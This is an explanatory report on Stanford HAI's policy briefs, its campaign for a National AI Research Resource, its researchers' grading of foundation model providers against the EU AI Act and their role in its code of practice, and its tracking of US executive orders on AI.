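# Stanford HAI's policy publications and its work with governments, 2019 to 2026

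## What HAI publishes for policymakers, and how the programme began

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) funds research on artificial intelligence, runs courses and publishes documents for governments. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li, James Landay and Chris Manning founded it in 2019 with John Etchemendy, a former Stanford provost. Li and Etchemendy were its first directors. Two Stanford groups share much of its policy work. The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), a centre within HAI that Percy Liang directs, studies foundation models, which are AI models that are trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. The Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), led by the law professor Daniel Ho, often writes with HAI about governments' own use of AI.

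Landay now directs HAI. Stanford merged HAI with its data science initiative in May 2026 and kept the HAI name for the combined institute, according to Stanford University's *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute* (2026). Li holds the title of founding director. She remains a senior fellow, co-chairs the advisory council with former Stanford president John Hennessy, and advises the current president on AI. Etchemendy remains a senior fellow and adviser. Russell Wald, who led HAI's policy work in its early years, is executive director.

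### The brief series and what grew out of it

Etchemendy and Li announced a series of policy briefs on 24 September 2020 in Stanford HAI's *Announcing the HAI Policy Brief Series* (2020), describing them as a "conduit" for bringing academic research to policymakers and regulators. The main line would cover original AI research, from the behavioural sciences to international affairs. A health care line would draw on Stanford's medical school, and HAI's Digital Economy Lab would write about the economics of technology and the future of work. The first brief analysed how the US federal government uses AI. HAI also made a submission to the European Commission that year.

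The range has since widened. Stanford HAI's *Policy*, the programme's main web page, distinguishes translating research for a policy audience from producing original policy research. A policy brief does the first, restating academic work in a few pages. An issue brief is also short, but it addresses a policy problem directly and proposes a response. On 11 November 2026, for example, Danielle Sutton, Vera Lummis and Ho published one on how agencies can evaluate AI tools in high-stakes public services.

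White papers are longer and contain original analysis and recommendations. Lummis, Angela Aristidou and Rob Reich published one on 7 October 2026 about partnerships between nonprofits and the companies that build the most advanced AI. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart warned in another, dated 28 September, that America's advantage over China in scientific and technical talent is narrowing fast.

A response to request is a written submission to a government body that has asked for comments. On 19 October 2026, sixteen Stanford scholars sent the US Food and Drug Administration one about medical devices that use generative AI. The remaining types are explainers and testimony, and Stanford HAI's *Policy Publications*, a list from 2024, has an example of each. An explainer explains a law or government programme, such as one from February 2024 on the progress of a presidential order on AI. Testimony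 is the text of a scholar's statement to a legislature, such as Michelle Mello's to the Senate Finance Committee that same month.

Stanford HAI's annual report for 2024–25 lists 17 publications: nine policy briefs, four responses to federal agencies, two issue briefs and two white papers. More than 70 scholars worked on them.

### From experiment to brief: labels on AI-written messages

Stanford HAI's policy brief *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (30 July 2025) shows how HAI adapts a study for policymakers. The EU's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content, and two bills introduced in Congress in 2023 would have imposed similar requirements. The researchers asked whether a label makes a message less persuasive.

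To find out, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues recruited 1,725 Americans online in July 2024 for *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) and kept the 1,601 who passed an attention check. Each participant rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it, and rated it again. The four policies concerned geoengineering, drug imports, salaries for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. The team picked subjects on which few people hold firm views, so that the messages could plausibly change opinions. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers corrected factual errors by hand. Everyone given the same policy read the same message, but it was randomly labelled as the work of an expert AI model, labelled as the work of a human policy expert, or left unlabelled.

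The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made little difference. With the AI label, support rose 0.11 points more than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) and 1.04 points less than with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). Neither difference is statistically significant. Readers had not ignored the label, since 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it.

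The comparison with no label matters most for the law, because human writing would normally carry none. For that comparison, the data are good evidence against a large effect, but they do not establish that the effect is zero. At the edge of the interval, a label would remove less than two of nearly ten points. The team had sized the sample to detect a three-point difference between the AI and human labels. In the journal version, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that even a small effect could matter across a large population, such as in an election. They also note that both labels included the word "expert", which a legal notice probably would not.

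The brief conveys the main result accurately but overstates it. It refers to the labels' "inability to affect persuasiveness", which is a stronger claim than a null result of this precision supports. It also reports no significant change regardless of demographics, although in the underlying paper older participants reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one, by 3.13 points. The brief advises policymakers to keep studying disclosure rules and to consider other measures, such as media literacy education and limiting the spread of AI-generated content. The data support further study but not those particular measures, which the experiment did not test.

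Later work on text supports the central finding. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), conversation with a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points without an AI notice and 13.1 points with one. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect, so the information in a disclosure seems to matter a good deal. But the word "content" in the brief's title is too broad. In two experiments with AI-generated images, reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels lowered belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The brief is therefore not evidence against labelling fake photographs.

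### Whose views the documents carry

Many HAI documents carry a disclaimer that the views in them are the authors' own, even when HAI publishes and promotes them. The advice on labelling is therefore that of Gallegos and six co-authors, and the submission on medical devices is that of its sixteen signatories. This is easy to forget because the documents appear under HAI's name and HAI counts them among its achievements. Authors can also come from outside Stanford. For example, HAI lists a September 2026 response to California officials that Reich wrote with Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley.

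HAI does sometimes campaign as an institution. It did so over public computing power for researchers, before it had published a single brief.

### The National AI Research Resource

In late 2019 Li and Etchemendy began urging the US government to build a National Research Cloud, which would give academic researchers affordable computing power and secure access to government data. In Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020), published that March, they pointed out that Google had used nearly $1.5 million of computing to train one chatbot, more than most university projects could afford. Etchemendy told the news site Axios, in *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020), that someone at a college in a state like Kansas had "no way" to do such research.

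They asked for a federal task force to plan the cloud. HAI got the leaders of 22 universities to support a joint letter, then delayed sending it when the pandemic began. By the end of June, the universities had sent a letter and the idea had become a bill, according to VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020). Two of the bill's corporate supporters, Amazon's AWS and Google, sell cloud computing.

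Congress passed the National AI Research Resource Task Force Act in December 2020 as part of the annual defence bill. HAI then set out to influence the resource's design. In Stanford HAI's *How to Build a National AI Research Resource* (2021), Wald described a law school course whose students would investigate the options and give the task force a report. His intended message to the task force was "We just made your job significantly easier." Ho, Wald and the privacy scholar Jennifer King published the resulting white paper in October 2021. Stanford RegLab's *Building a National AI Research Resource* describes nearly ten months of work on how to create, run and maintain the resource. HAI also had a more direct route to the task force because Li was a member, according to her biography in Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

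The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, chaired the NAIRR Task Force jointly with the White House science office. According to NSF, the members held 11 public meetings and made two formal requests for public input. In January 2023 they delivered their plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*. It called for $2.6 billion over six years, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023).

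NSF then started a pilot in January 2024 with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, and by September 2026 it had counted more than 800 research projects that used the pilot. That month the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced an award of $35 million over five years to set up a permanent operations centre. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) lists the centre's duties, which include a national portal, user support and coordination among the suppliers of computing. The award is much smaller than the task force's request because it pays for running the service and not for the machines.

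No law yet establishes the resource permanently. The CREATE AI Act would do so, and the House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) dates that vote to 25 June 2026 and lists no later action. The Senate version, the U.S. Senate's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), went to the Commerce Committee on 29 April. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR* lists two Democratic and two Republican sponsors.

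HAI has an unusually good claim to influence here. Its directors made the proposal in public before Congress acted, and VentureBeat, an outside news site, credited them with proposing it first. RegLab says only that they were "one of the first" to call for it. Stanford Law School's *Stanford Team Develops a Blueprint for a National Research Cloud* also credits Wald with helping to get the proposal into legislation. But 21 other universities, whose own researchers would use the cloud, and several large companies wanted the same thing, and the record does not show how much influence HAI had compared with them.

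### Training for officials

HAI brings senior congressional staff to Stanford each August for a three-day boot camp, most recently on 10 to 12 August 2026. Sessions covered data, chips, safety, health care, energy and national security. Stanford scholars led most of them, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke at a keynote dinner with Li and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The year before, 25 staffers attended and 43 faculty and scholars took part. Landay, Li and Wald also used their welcome letter to advocate for research funding, telling the staffers that American leadership in AI requires "sustained investment in the academic research ecosystem". HAI worked with the General Services Administration and the White House budget office to design a training series for federal employees. It also offers public servants anywhere a free online course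 through the learning platform Apolitical. A total of 1,234 policymakers from 80 countries took the course in 2024–25.

### Funding, industry ties and safeguards

HAI depends mainly on gifts. Its income in the 2025 financial year was $36.2 million. Stanford HAI attributes $30.3 million of this to "gifts and other income", $4.6 million to endowment payouts and $1.4 million to sponsored research. The accounts do not separate companies' payments from private donations. Companies can join as affiliates, and members include IBM, the investment firm Felicis and the consultancy Accenture. In 2024–25 the industry programmes funded more than 50 research projects, which benefited over 40 faculty members. Technology companies have also supplied computing. Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2022) records $2.5 million in Google cloud credits for 59 projects in one year, and $330,000 in Microsoft credits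 for 11 more.

Critics of industry money in academic AI policy work worry that funders favour scholars and questions that suit them, that researchers who need the next grant grow cautious, and that companies use a university's credibility when they meet officials. They do not usually allege that companies buy conclusions. HAI also has ties to industry through its people. Hennessy chairs the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Li runs an AI company, World Labs, according to her Hoover Institution biography. None of this shows that money changed a recommendation, and HAI has published proposals for rules that would bind companies. In an August 2026 issue brief, Ella Genasci Smith, Victor Wu and King called for a legal duty of loyalty on the developers and deployers of AI agents.

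HAI's stated safeguards only partly address this concern. Since 2021–22 its grant programmes have included an Ethics and Society Review of proposals. Landay has also called openness in publication, code and data the institute's defining commitment, and this openness lets outsiders check the research. Neither measure limits what a corporate affiliate may ask of HAI. The 2025 annual report does not list affiliate fees or include a rule separating affiliates from the policy publications.

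## HAI's work on the EU AI Act, 2020 to 2026

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a white paper on AI in February 2020 and a first draft of the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each took a position and negotiated with the Commission over the final text. They reached a political agreement in December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages.

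### The 2020 submission

HAI's involvement began with the white paper. Marietje Schaake was a Dutch member of the European Parliament until 2019 and then became a policy fellow at HAI. On 15 June 2020 she sent the Commission proposals from a group called "Wonks and Techies", made up mostly of Stanford students and staff. The contributors wrote in their own names, not for HAI.

In *Input on the European Commission White Paper "On Artificial Intelligence"*, Schaake, Appel and colleagues (2020) objected to a single "high risk" class because it lumped very different harms together. They wanted a scale from low to high risk and from material to immaterial harm, so that regulators could treat a threat to life separately from a breach of privacy. Data on shopping preferences might count as low risk, because a company can strip out personal details, while data for weapons systems would need much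 closer scrutiny.

A high-risk application would need government certification before anyone used it, while the developer of a low-risk one would only have to publish a third-party audit. National governments would certify the auditors. Vendors of high-risk systems would also have to produce a "bias impact statement", an idea the group took from the Brookings Institution and the AI Now Institute. The statement would set out the system's intended use, the ethnicity, age and gender mix of its data, its results on several measures of fairness, and a way for users to challenge discrimination. An AI Oversight Board, modelled on the EU's data protection board, would supervise how member states carried out the rules.

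Several of these ideas resemble parts of the final Act. It bans a few uses of AI, places heavy duties on high-risk uses and places lighter transparency duties on some others. Providers of high-risk systems must complete a conformity assessment before sale. Many may do the assessment themselves, which is a weaker check than government certification. The Act sets up a European AI Board that brings the member states together. It requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but it doesn't require a separate bias impact statement. These similarities don't show that the submission influenced the law, since the white paper had already suggested checks before sale for high-risk systems and the Commission received more than 1,200 responses to its consultation.

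### Grading companies against the Parliament's draft

The Commission's first draft did not deal with foundation models. Parliament added duties for their providers in the version it adopted on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. A day later CRFM published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which found that providers largely did not yet meet these duties.

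The team identified 22 requirements in the draft and scored the 12 that it could assess from public information. Three of the 12 were about training data, two were on computing and energy, four were on the model and three were on its deployment. Stanford CRFM published its reasons for leaving out the other ten. Five, such as registration in an EU database, made little sense before the law existed. Two were trivial, two overlapped with other requirements, and one covered a ten-year period that had not yet passed for any provider.

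Stanford CRFM's *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers' Compliance* gives the criteria for scoring each requirement from 0 to 4, for a maximum total of 48. For computing, a provider earned one point each for disclosing the model's size, the training time and hardware, the total number of training operations, and context such as who supplied the computing. For copyright, a provider got 0 for disclosing nothing and 4 for separating copyrighted from other material in detail.

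Two of the authors independently scored ten providers, each represented by its flagship model. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the scorers would agree 30% of the time by chance, for instance, a kappa of 0.74 means that they agreed about 82% of the time. All four authors then settled the final scores in discussion. The kappa is good evidence that the two scorers applied the rubric consistently, but not that the rubric interprets the law correctly, since two people can agree on a mistaken reading.

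BLOOM, an open model from the company Hugging Face and the BigScience research collaboration, scored highest, with 36. Google's PaLM 2 scored 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 25 and Meta's LLaMA 21, according to Tech Brew's *Stanford: Most large AI systems don't meet proposed EU requirements*. Anthropic scored 7 and the German company Aleph Alpha scored lowest, with 5, as Axios reported in *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds*. Most providers did badly on copyright, energy, risk mitigation, and evaluation and testing.

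Open models, which others can download, and closed models, which stay on the company's servers, had different weaknesses. The open developer EleutherAI scored 19 out of 20 on data and computing, and the closed PaLM 2 scored 11 out of 12 on deployment. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that open developers tend to value transparency, whereas companies with commercial products may see their data as a competitive advantage or a legal liability. But once a model is open, its developer has little control over how people use it. LLaMA, though open, had a lower total score than the closed PaLM 2 and GPT-4.

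### Could one company have complied?

No provider came close to the maximum score of 48, so the authors asked whether full compliance was feasible. They took the higher of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement, which added up to 42, or almost 90% of the maximum. From this and their knowledge of the industry, they concluded that providers could meet the 12 requirements.

The calculation does not show that one company could achieve all the best scores at once. Suppose one company scores 4 and 0 on two requirements and another scores 0 and 4. Their combined best is a perfect 8, even if some conflict between the requirements prevents any single company from scoring more than 4 in total. The authors would also need to show that a company can earn points on one requirement without losing them on another.

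BLOOM scored 36 and the combination 42, so BLOOM needed only six more points to match GPT-4 on every requirement where GPT-4 did better. According to Greenberg, in *Are AI Models Ready to Comply with the EU AI Act?*, BLOOM scored 0 and GPT-4 scored 2 for naming the EU countries where the model was available. BLOOM's makers could presumably have earned those two points quickly by supplying a list. Some of the other four may have been harder for an open model to earn.

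To reach a score of 42, OpenAI would have had to gain 17 points, all in areas where BLOOM did better. GPT-4's gaps included copyright, computing and energy, according to Techzine's *Research: 'Foundation models largely non-compliant with AI Act'*. OpenAI knew how large its model was and how much computing it had used, but chose not to publish these facts, citing competition and safety. A company running a closed service is technically able to disclose them, so the obstacle was mainly commercial. This supports the researchers' view that regulation could change companies' conduct, but the score does not measure what the change would cost them.

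Even the combination did not earn full marks. The draft required providers to explain why they could not mitigate whatever risks remained, and none of the ten did so, though such an explanation may be easy to write.

### What the scores leave out

The rubric's criteria sometimes differed from the draft's requirements, so a good score did not guarantee legal compliance. The draft required providers to name the member states where a model was available. Naming them earned only 2 points on the rubric, while a detailed account of practice in each state earned 4, so a company could arguably meet the legal requirement and still lose half the marks. The draft also required developers to design models that use less energy and can record their consumption, but it suspended this duty until technical standards existed. The rubric mostly gave points for publishing energy and emissions figures.

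The newsletter kaitchup pointed out that the companies had trained and released these models before the draft appeared, and that some could easily have earned more points if they had known the rules. The low scores in June 2023 are therefore weak evidence of how hard compliance would be for a company that had time to prepare.

The authors raised several of these reservations themselves, writing that their reading of the draft was "not genuine statutory interpretation", that the law would change, and that they had seen only public information. They also acknowledged that the ten unscored requirements included some of the most demanding, so their scores understate how hard it would be to comply with all 22. Daniel Zhang, an HAI policy manager and co-author, told Tech Brew that the draft did not specify how regulators would evaluate companies. The study is best read as strong evidence of how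 much companies disclosed in mid-2023.

### A compromise for the negotiators

HAI brought the findings to one of the Act's negotiators within weeks. At an HAI panel moderated by Schaake on 5 July 2023, Bommasani said the draft gave researchers no access to models for evaluation. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, promised to take up the issue immediately, according to Stanford HAI's *Analyzing the European Union AI Act* (2023).

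By late November the negotiations had stalled over foundation models. Parliament wanted binding requirements, while France, Germany and Italy favoured "mandatory self-regulation". Spain, which held the Council's presidency, was promoting two tiers of duties. On 1 December Bommasani, Tatsunori Hashimoto, Ho, Schaake and Liang published a detailed version of the two-tier idea through Stanford CRFM (2023). They presented it as common ground between the parties but said it was "not our view on what constitutes ideal regulation".

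The lower tier would cover all foundation models from commercial or well-resourced providers. Providers would register each model in a public EU database and publish a report on its data, computing, energy use, capabilities, risks and test results. The paper informally rated most of these items "minimal cost" and a few "some cost". The estimates left out legal staff, although the paper acknowledged that disclosing data sources might need legal review because it could expose a company to lawsuits. For a company worried about copyright claims, legal review could be the largest cost.

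The upper tier would add duties for providers of "high-impact" models. They would have to secure their systems, try to break their own models and report the results, and give approved independent auditors enough access to examine the models. They would also have to report harmful events to a central government platform and let users and other outsiders report them too. The paper gives no confident estimate of what this tier would cost.

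A model would enter the upper tier once it had a demonstrated effect on society. The paper suggested measures including the numbers of paying customers, users, queries and applications built on the model. The AI Office, a new unit within the Commission, would set the threshold and be able to change it quickly. Usage is hard to count for open models because anyone can copy them, so the paper proposed that applications declare which models they use, much as scientific papers cite their sources.

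### How the final Act compares

Bommasani, Hau and colleagues published *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* on the day the Act entered into force, comparing it with Parliament's draft and CRFM's own proposal. They counted 25 requirements for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for foundation models, and grouped them by the providers they applied to: all providers, providers of models with systemic risk (the Act's label for the most capable models), providers of open models without systemic risk, and providers of other models without systemic risk.

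| | CRFM's proposal | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Upper tier | "High-impact" models | Models with "systemic risk" |
| Main threshold | Demonstrated effect on society | 10^25 training operations |
| Main recipients of disclosures | The public | Governments and companies that build on the model |
| Access for outside auditors | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | From developers, users and others | From developers |

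The Act's two tiers match CRFM's structure, but CRFM did not originate them. The Commission had suggested a "two-tier compromise solution" in early October, according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023), and CRFM explicitly followed Spain's approach.

The thresholds take effect at different times. A developer can count the operations used in training, so the Act can impose its duties before anyone uses the model. A model's effect on society is visible only after release, so under CRFM's test a powerful new model would begin in the lower tier. That seems a serious weakness if the worry is a dangerous capability that could do harm within days. But training computation is a crude measure of a model's influence. By the estimates that Bommasani and colleagues used, eight models had passed 10^25 operations by August 2024, including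 GPT-4 and ByteDance's MegaScale, which had far fewer users than GPT-4. The Act leaves some room for CRFM's approach, since the AI Office may also consider how many businesses and registered users a model has.

The Act requires providers of these models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training data. This is the only disclosure duty specific to these models that serves the public directly. Providers give most other information to governments or to companies that build on their models, so outside researchers could not repeat a study like CRFM's using only what the law makes public.

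The other two gaps concern what regulators can learn after release. The Act gives independent researchers and auditors no right to examine general-purpose models, even though the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data from large online platforms. The AI Act does require providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, so CRFM's summary slightly overstates the gap when it describes adverse event reporting as absent. The Act lacks a channel for reports from users and other outsiders, who may see harms that a company has missed or would rather not report. Stanford authors have also pressed for such reporting, and for legal protection of outside testers, in the United States.

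### Stanford scholars and the code of practice

The Act sets out duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, and a code of practice fills in the detail. On 30 September 2024 the Commission named 13 independent experts to lead the drafting (Kroet, 2024, *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*). Three had Stanford ties. Schaake chaired the working group on companies' internal risk management and governance, and Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student in computer science, was one of its vice-chairs. Bommasani was vice-chair for transparency. The Commission's biographies, reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024), linked Schaake and Bommasani to HAI but Reuel only to other Stanford laboratories and to Harvard.

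The AI Office chose the three for their own expertise, and they did not represent HAI. Their task was to turn comments from about 1,000 participants into successive drafts. Shortly before the announcement, three members of Parliament asked the Commission how it was selecting the chairs and how the chairs could finish in so little time. The members had received no answer when the names were announced.

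All three signed the first draft, by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, about three months late. Oliver and Bommasani wrote its transparency chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*. The chapter provides a standard form for documenting a model, and companies share the information with businesses that build on the model and, on request, with the AI Office. Bommasani had argued for disclosure to the public since 2023, but the chapter implements legal duties to inform those businesses and the AI Office, not the public.

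The code partly fills the two gaps. In its safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, companies commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Under the detailed measures, companies should also make it easier for users and other outsiders to report incidents. To help monitor models after release, they should give independent evaluators free access to them, with some exceptions. This is close to what CRFM wanted, but the AI Office does not certify the evaluators, and the code is voluntary.

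The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that had signed the whole code by September 2026, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta was not on the list. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance by other means.

After the August 2024 analysis, Stanford contributed to EU AI law mainly through these individual appointments. The responses to governments that HAI published in September and October 2026 went to California and US federal officials.

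### Which duties now apply

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them for new models in August 2026 and will gain it for models already on the market in August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until technical standards or other support were ready.

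Early results are poor for the one public disclosure, companies' summaries of their training data. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin grades these summaries from A+ to F in *GPAI Training Transparency*. The news site Euractiv reported in March 2026 that researchers had trouble finding the summaries, and in August it called them "half-hearted".

Companies have also become less open overall. CRFM followed its 2023 study with a regular index of what developers disclose, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Part of the fall may reflect new indicators and newly added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. Even full compliance with the Act might not raise these scores much, because developers can meet most of the Act's requirements by sending documents that the public never sees.

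## Advice to US governments, 2022 to 2026

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's. Presidents have set much of federal AI policy through executive orders, which direct agencies to act and can be canceled by a later president. Since 2022, Stanford scholars have studied whether agencies obey these orders, answered agencies' requests for advice, and testified to Congress. In California, Fei-Fei Li opposed one AI safety bill and then co-led the expert group whose report preceded a second AI safety bill.

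### Did agencies carry out the orders?

Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho published the first study, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, in December 2022. Two of the pillars were executive orders from President Trump's first term, and the third was the AI in Government Act of 2020. The researchers looked for public evidence that the government had met each requirement. According to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, they also searched more than 200 agencies for statements of each agency's legal powers over AI and lists of how it used AI itself.

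Stanford researchers could confirm fewer than 40% of the requirements as implemented. Only 12% of the agencies concerned had published the required plan describing their regulatory powers. The 12% figure is more reliable because agencies had to post these plans publicly, so any agency that had posted nothing had not complied. The 40% figure is less certain because agencies can finish other tasks without announcing it, so a search of public records will miss some completed work.

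President Biden signed a much larger executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Scholars from HAI, RegLab and CRFM divided it into 150 requirements and tracked them in a public spreadsheet. Agencies reported completing every action due within 90 days, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

Caroline Meinhardt and six co-authors tested this claim in Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024). They counted a requirement as implemented only if they found sufficient evidence beyond the White House's announcement, such as an agency statement or independent reporting. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) met this standard because it had a website and its partners had announced it. Of the 21 requirements due by then, the team confirmed 11 as fully implemented,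 rated eight as in progress, and found no conclusive evidence for the other two. For example, the White House said the Department of Transportation had set up a working group on AI, but the team found no specific information about it elsewhere.

The team described this as a 90% success rate, counting the eight requirements in progress as successes. HAI's overview page now gives 52% for the same data. The lower figure is a better test of the claim that everything was complete, but it does not disprove it, because some requirements called for continuing work and agencies had security reasons to withhold some details, such as their assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure. At 180 days, the team confirmed 49 of 69 requirements, or 71%.

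Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Mirac Suzgun and four co-authors, covered fewer duties in more depth. Under Biden's order and a related memo from the White House budget office, agencies had to appoint chief AI officers and publish plans for complying with the memo. The researchers examined public information on 266 agencies as of 20 October 2024. Eighty (30%) had named a chief AI officer on an official website, including 94% of the 35 largest or most prominent agencies. Most of the officers (89%) already had another main job, such as chief information officer, and only one came from outside government.

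Of those 35 agencies, 86% had published a compliance plan or a statement about their AI use. The paper compares this with the 12% from the 2022 study. The improvement looks real, but the comparison overstates it because the two figures cover different documents and different groups of agencies. Of all 266 agencies, only 55 (about 21%) had published either document.

Of the 42 agencies that filed full plans, 25 reported developing guidance on generative AI, but only nine explained how their safeguards worked in practice. About two thirds of agencies had not requested money specifically for AI. The rest requested an average of $270,000 to run the chief AI officer's office, which must exclude the Defense Department's request for $435 million. FedScoop reported that the researchers saw agencies' reliance on officers with two jobs as a sign of the government's shortage of AI talent.

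HAI published this study on 17 January 2025. Three days later, President Trump rescinded Biden's order. HAI no longer updates its tracker. The Office of Management and Budget replaced the memo in April but kept the chief AI officers and the compliance plans. In their later plans, agencies cited many of the same barriers, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump*.

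The HAI team believes its first study had some effect. In their 2024 assessment, Meinhardt and her co-authors wrote that Congress had responded to the criticism and to growing media attention by holding hearings and asking agencies for regular updates. This is HAI's own account, and the media attention alone might have prompted the same response.

### Advice on accountability and open models

In March 2022, HAI scholars answered a White House request with eight strategies for the government's AI research plan (*Recommendations on Updating the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, 2022). In 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, asked how to hold AI developers accountable.

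Stanford scholars sent two separate answers in June 2023, both labelled "on behalf of" HAI. In one, *Responses to NTIA's Request for Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argued that the government cannot govern foundation models without information about them. They wanted it to monitor the models' supply chain, meaning the data and computing that go into them and the products built on them. They also asked for public evaluations of the models and for research on safeguards for open models.

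Jennifer King wrote the other answer, on personal data. She argued that individual privacy rights and rules for single industries could not restrain the large-scale data collection that AI requires, and she called for a comprehensive federal privacy law, which Congress has still not passed. NTIA's March 2024 report supported standard disclosures, more investment in evaluation and independent audits of high-risk systems.

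In early 2024 NTIA asked a narrower question about models with openly available weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Scholars from HAI, CRFM, RegLab and other institutions urged the agency to judge these models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing tools. If an open model gives instructions for an attack that people can already find in library books, its marginal risk is small, even if the attack is very dangerous.

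Sayash Kapoor and colleagues had set out this method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst first identifies a specific threat, then asks how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps.

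NTIA also used marginal risk in its July 2024 report. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time, but did not rule out restrictions in the future. The scholars and the agency agreed on the immediate policy, but NTIA put more emphasis on preparing to change it. It wanted the government to collect evidence continuously, compare it with set thresholds and be ready to act. NTIA cited the work by Kapoor and colleagues, so in this case there is evidence that an agency used research by Stanford scholars and their co-authors. It is harder to say whether the research changed NTIA's conclusion, since many companies and open-source groups also opposed restrictions.

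### The AI Action Plan

In February 2025, the second Trump administration asked for advice on a national AI Action Plan. Stanford HAI responded with *Response to OSTP's Request for Information* (2025), by Meinhardt, Daniel Zhang, Rishi Bommasani, King, Russell Wald, Percy Liang and Ho. The White House published its plan that July.

| Request in March 2025 | Plan of July 2025 |
|---|---|
| No broad limits on open models | Encourages open models and sets no limits on them |
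| Sustained public funding for basic research | Makes AI research a priority but commits no sum |
| Establish and fully fund NAIRR | Supports the pilot and a "lean and sustainable" permanent operation |
| Transparency requirements for developers | No general duty to disclose |
| Adverse event reporting | Measures for responding to AI incidents and sharing information on vulnerabilities, but no general reporting system |
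| Safe harbors for outside researchers | None |
| Chief AI officers and more technical staff | A formal council of chief AI officers and staff exchanges between agencies |
| Cooperation with states on AI rules | Federal funding decisions may take account of a state's AI rules |

The plan largely matched the scholars' requests on open models and government capacity. It included almost none of the duties they wanted for companies, and its position on the states was nearly the opposite of theirs. The matches are weak evidence that the scholars influenced the plan, because the government received more than 10,000 comments and the administration had already said it supported lighter regulation.

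The paper argued that companies neglect research with no quick commercial return. Its examples of what public money can achieve included the gene-editing tool CRISPR, early internet protocols and ImageNet, the image collection that helped to start the current era of AI. These examples are all successes, so they do not show what an extra dollar of funding would typically produce. Universities such as Stanford would also receive some of the money, and Li led the creation of ImageNet. The plan supported research, but the administration's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut the National Science Foundation's funding by more than half.

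The proposals for companies were meant to give the government better information at low cost. To support the transparency proposal, the authors cited higher scores in CRFM's transparency index. Those scores show that companies could disclose more, but they do not measure the cost of disclosure. The authors also expected common standards to start a "race to the top", but the average score fell sharply in the next edition of the index. That drop is evidence against relying on companies' goodwill and gives some support to a legal requirement.

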